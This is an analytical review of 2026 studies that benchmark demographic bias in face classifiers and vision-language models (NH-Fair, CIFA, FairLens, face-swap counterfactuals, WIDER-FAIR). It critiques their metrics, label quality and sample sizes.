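*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary image classifiers with vision-language models on seven datasets. Its benchmark, NH-Fair, mainly tests whether bias-reduction methods can help one group without harming another. Many of these methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary classifier.

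On UTKFace, the models classified gender, and the researchers compared the results for White people with those for everyone else. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned image classifier | 92.75 | 91.78 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 96.78 | 95.76 | 2.36 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 97.12 | 96.34 | 1.81 |
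| Llama 4 Scout | 97.02 | 96.29 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.25 | 96.89 | 0.85 |

The vision-language models were more accurate without training on the dataset, but their gaps were not always smaller. Gaps were much larger on some other tasks. When the researchers asked whether celebrities had wavy hair, LLaVA's accuracy differed by 20.75 points between women and men. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. LLaVA's average gap across five datasets rose from 3.9 points for its smallest version to 7.3 for its largest.

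When error rates are near 3%, mistakes in UTKFace's labels can greatly affect the results. If the share of wrong gender labels were one percentage point higher for non-White people than for White people, that alone could produce a larger gap than Gemma's. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may contain label noise but do not estimate how much. They also describe UTKFace as 57.6% White and 42.4% other, apparently swapping the two figures, since White faces make up 42.4% of the uncropped dataset.

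Merging everyone who isn't White into one group can hide failures in smaller groups. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) instead searched for small groups on which gender classifiers fail badly. They defined these groups by combining labels such as race and age with image features such as brightness and sharpness. They tested two ordinary image classifiers, not vision-language models, on UTKFace, FairFace and CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. On UTKFace, one classifier was right for 92.34% of all faces but only 65.91% of those in its worst group, a gap of 26.43 points. For the other classifier, the gap was 19.48 points.

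The researchers excluded very small groups but did not give the minimum size. A score of 65.91% could mean 29 correct answers out of 44, in which case the true accuracy could plausibly be from 51% to 78%. Choosing the worst of many groups also exaggerates the gap. If 50 groups of 44 faces all had a true accuracy of 92.34%, the worst would typically score about 82% by chance. The classifier probably has a real weakness, but the true gap may well be smaller than 26 points.

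Aslam and colleagues do not name the worst group either. It might consist of young children, whose gender is hard to judge from a face. Brightness is also an imperfect measure of lighting, because in a close-up it depends partly on skin colour.

The researchers then tried several ways of retraining the classifiers. The largest reduction took the gap from 26.43 points to 16.68. Almost a third of that reduction came from lower overall accuracy, which fell to 89.41%, and the rest from better results for the worst-performing group.

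### FairLens: hiring, policing and healthcare

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, September 2026) used UTKFace to test models' judgements instead of classification. It sampled 1,505 pictures of people labelled as aged 25 to 65 and asked eight models the same 69 questions about each picture. The questions concerned hiring, law enforcement and healthcare, and each model gave 103,845 answers.

Some of the 38 multiple-choice questions give all the facts needed to answer them. For example, one describes a candidate who meets every requirement and asks whether to shortlist them, so the answer should be yes whatever the face looks like. Others ask about something a face cannot show, such as whether the person is a police officer or a suspect, and the right answer is "Cannot tell". The remaining 31 questions are open-ended.

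The researchers used four kinds of measure:

- Soundness is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly by these rules.
- The parity gap is the largest difference between groups in how often the model gives an unfavourable answer, such as "Suspect" or a refusal to invite a qualified candidate.
- The association rate is how often the model assigns a role, health status or similar label when it should answer "Cannot tell". The association gap is the largest difference in this rate between groups.
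- The bias rate is the share of open-ended answers that another language model flags as biased.

The table gives averages across the three subject areas, in percent, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Soundness | Parity gap | Association rate | Association gap | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
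| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 1.2 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 2.7 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 82.2 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 14.6 |

Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest association gap because it almost never answered "Cannot tell" for anyone. An auditor who looked only at that gap would rank the model that most often gave unsupported answers as the fairest. All the models except GPT-5.2 have only 7 to 19 billion parameters, so larger or newer ones may behave differently.

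A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference. InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers to healthcare questions for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, which Khazaie and colleagues report as a ninefold difference. But if they calculated these rates over all six relevant questions, the model gave only one unfavourable answer for the sample's 171 Asian faces and about 19 for the 353 Black faces. One more unfavourable answer for an Asian face would have roughly halved the ratio.

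The association gap can miss stereotypes too, because it measures only whether a model answered, not what it answered. A model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have an association gap of zero. The parity gap would also miss this pattern, since it leaves out questions that have no unfavourable answer.

The bias rates for open-ended answers are hard to interpret. On hiring questions, the judging model flagged 18.6% of answers about men and 15.1% of those about women. It flagged 21.5% for people aged 60 or over and 15.8% for those under 30. By race, the rate was highest for White people (18.4%) and lowest for Black people (15.4%). White people in UTKFace tend to be older, so age may explain part of the racial difference. Some questions are also about appearance, such as which features a security officer might misread, so the judging model may flag answers for including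 relevant comments on appearance.

Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that UTKFace's two gender categories and mixed "Other" group limit their results, and that they report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The "Other" group has only 83 pictures and combines Latino and Middle Eastern people, so the test of who would be searched at a security checkpoint cannot show whether models are more suspicious of Middle Eastern people in particular. The 110 people in the oldest age group are all labelled 60 to 65, a range so narrow that an error of a few years could put someone in the wrong group.

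### Do perceived labels suit a test of stereotyping?

A model that sees only a picture can respond only to how the person looks, so an observer's label may suit this kind of test better than a self-reported one, such as those in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark. Ideally, though, the label would record what many observers agree on, and only one person checked UTKFace's labels.

Another problem is that pictures from the web may have been in a vision-language model's training data, possibly with captions or names. If the model recognises a well-known surgeon, it may answer "doctor" because it has memorised who the person is, not because of a stereotype. UTKFace's file names contain the labels, so a model trained on a public copy could have learned some of the answers to the gender test. Neither Khazaie and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report checking for either possibility. Photographs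 that have never been online would avoid the problem, but they are harder to obtain.

### Changing only the face in a photograph

Real photographs of different people also differ in clothing, background, pose and lighting. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these the same by editing the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations. A Google image editor produced ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of two genders and five racial groups, or 480 pictures in total. The background therefore cannot explain why a model responds differently to two versions of the same photograph.

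The researchers showed five models two versions of a photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, seemed better educated or would be more comfortable to ask for directions. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people to ask for directions. In the income comparisons, they often chose the other person over a Black woman. But the researchers had instructed the models to imitate how people might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. The results therefore show that the models can reproduce these stereotypes, not that they would apply them without being asked.

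In another task, closer to a real decision, three of the models acted as hiring managers and recommended a salary based on an occupation, a short biography and one of the edited portraits. With all occupations combined, race had a statistically significant effect on the recommendations of Llama 3.2, but not on those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues caution that combining occupations can hide effects that run in opposite directions.

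Editing also introduces new differences. The editor could change hairstyles and accessories if needed to make a face look natural. About 12% of the edited faces had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph, although excluding them barely changed the results for asking directions. Putting a woman's face on a man's body, or the reverse, may also affect a model's answers. The gender gap in salary guesses was somewhat larger for these mismatched pictures, but it remained when the researchers left them out.

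The apparent group now depends on how the image editor depicts a Latino or Middle Eastern face. Chen and colleagues checked the groups by using GPT-4o to label race and gender in some of the pictures, and both labels matched the intended group 97.9% of the time. The two models therefore largely agree, but people might judge the faces differently. The researchers also repeated part of the test with an OpenAI image editor. For some combinations of model and question, the gap ran in the same direction with both editors in every occupation, but for others it did so only half the time, as often as expected by chance.

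### Old labelling choices in a new dataset

A new dataset does not necessarily have better labels. In WIDER-FAIR, the June 2026 face-detection dataset by Moussi and colleagues, a single annotator sorted people into two sexes and four ethnic groups, the same four that UTKFace names as races: Asian, Black, Indian and White. If the annotator was unsure about any face in a picture, or thought it belonged to another group, the researchers removed the whole picture. Latino and Middle Eastern people are therefore either missing or counted in one of the four groups.

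Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity over skin tone partly because EU law protects ethnic origin and partly because lighting changes how dark skin looks. Their example is two pictures of Barack Obama in which his skin tone looks different. This is a good argument against judging skin tone from one picture, but Obama is a special case because an annotator who recognises him already knows how he identifies, while annotators can judge strangers only by their appearance.

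The researchers checked the labels by testing whether software could predict them from the labels of similar-looking faces, and it usually could. This suggests the annotator was consistent, but the check would not reveal a mistake the annotator made repeatedly about people who look alike. It also used only the clearest pictures.

The dataset can still help detect differences between its groups. In a test by sex, a detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's, which matches earlier findings that detectors miss men more often. When the researchers left men out of the training data, the gap grew from 3.0 to 7.7 percentage points.
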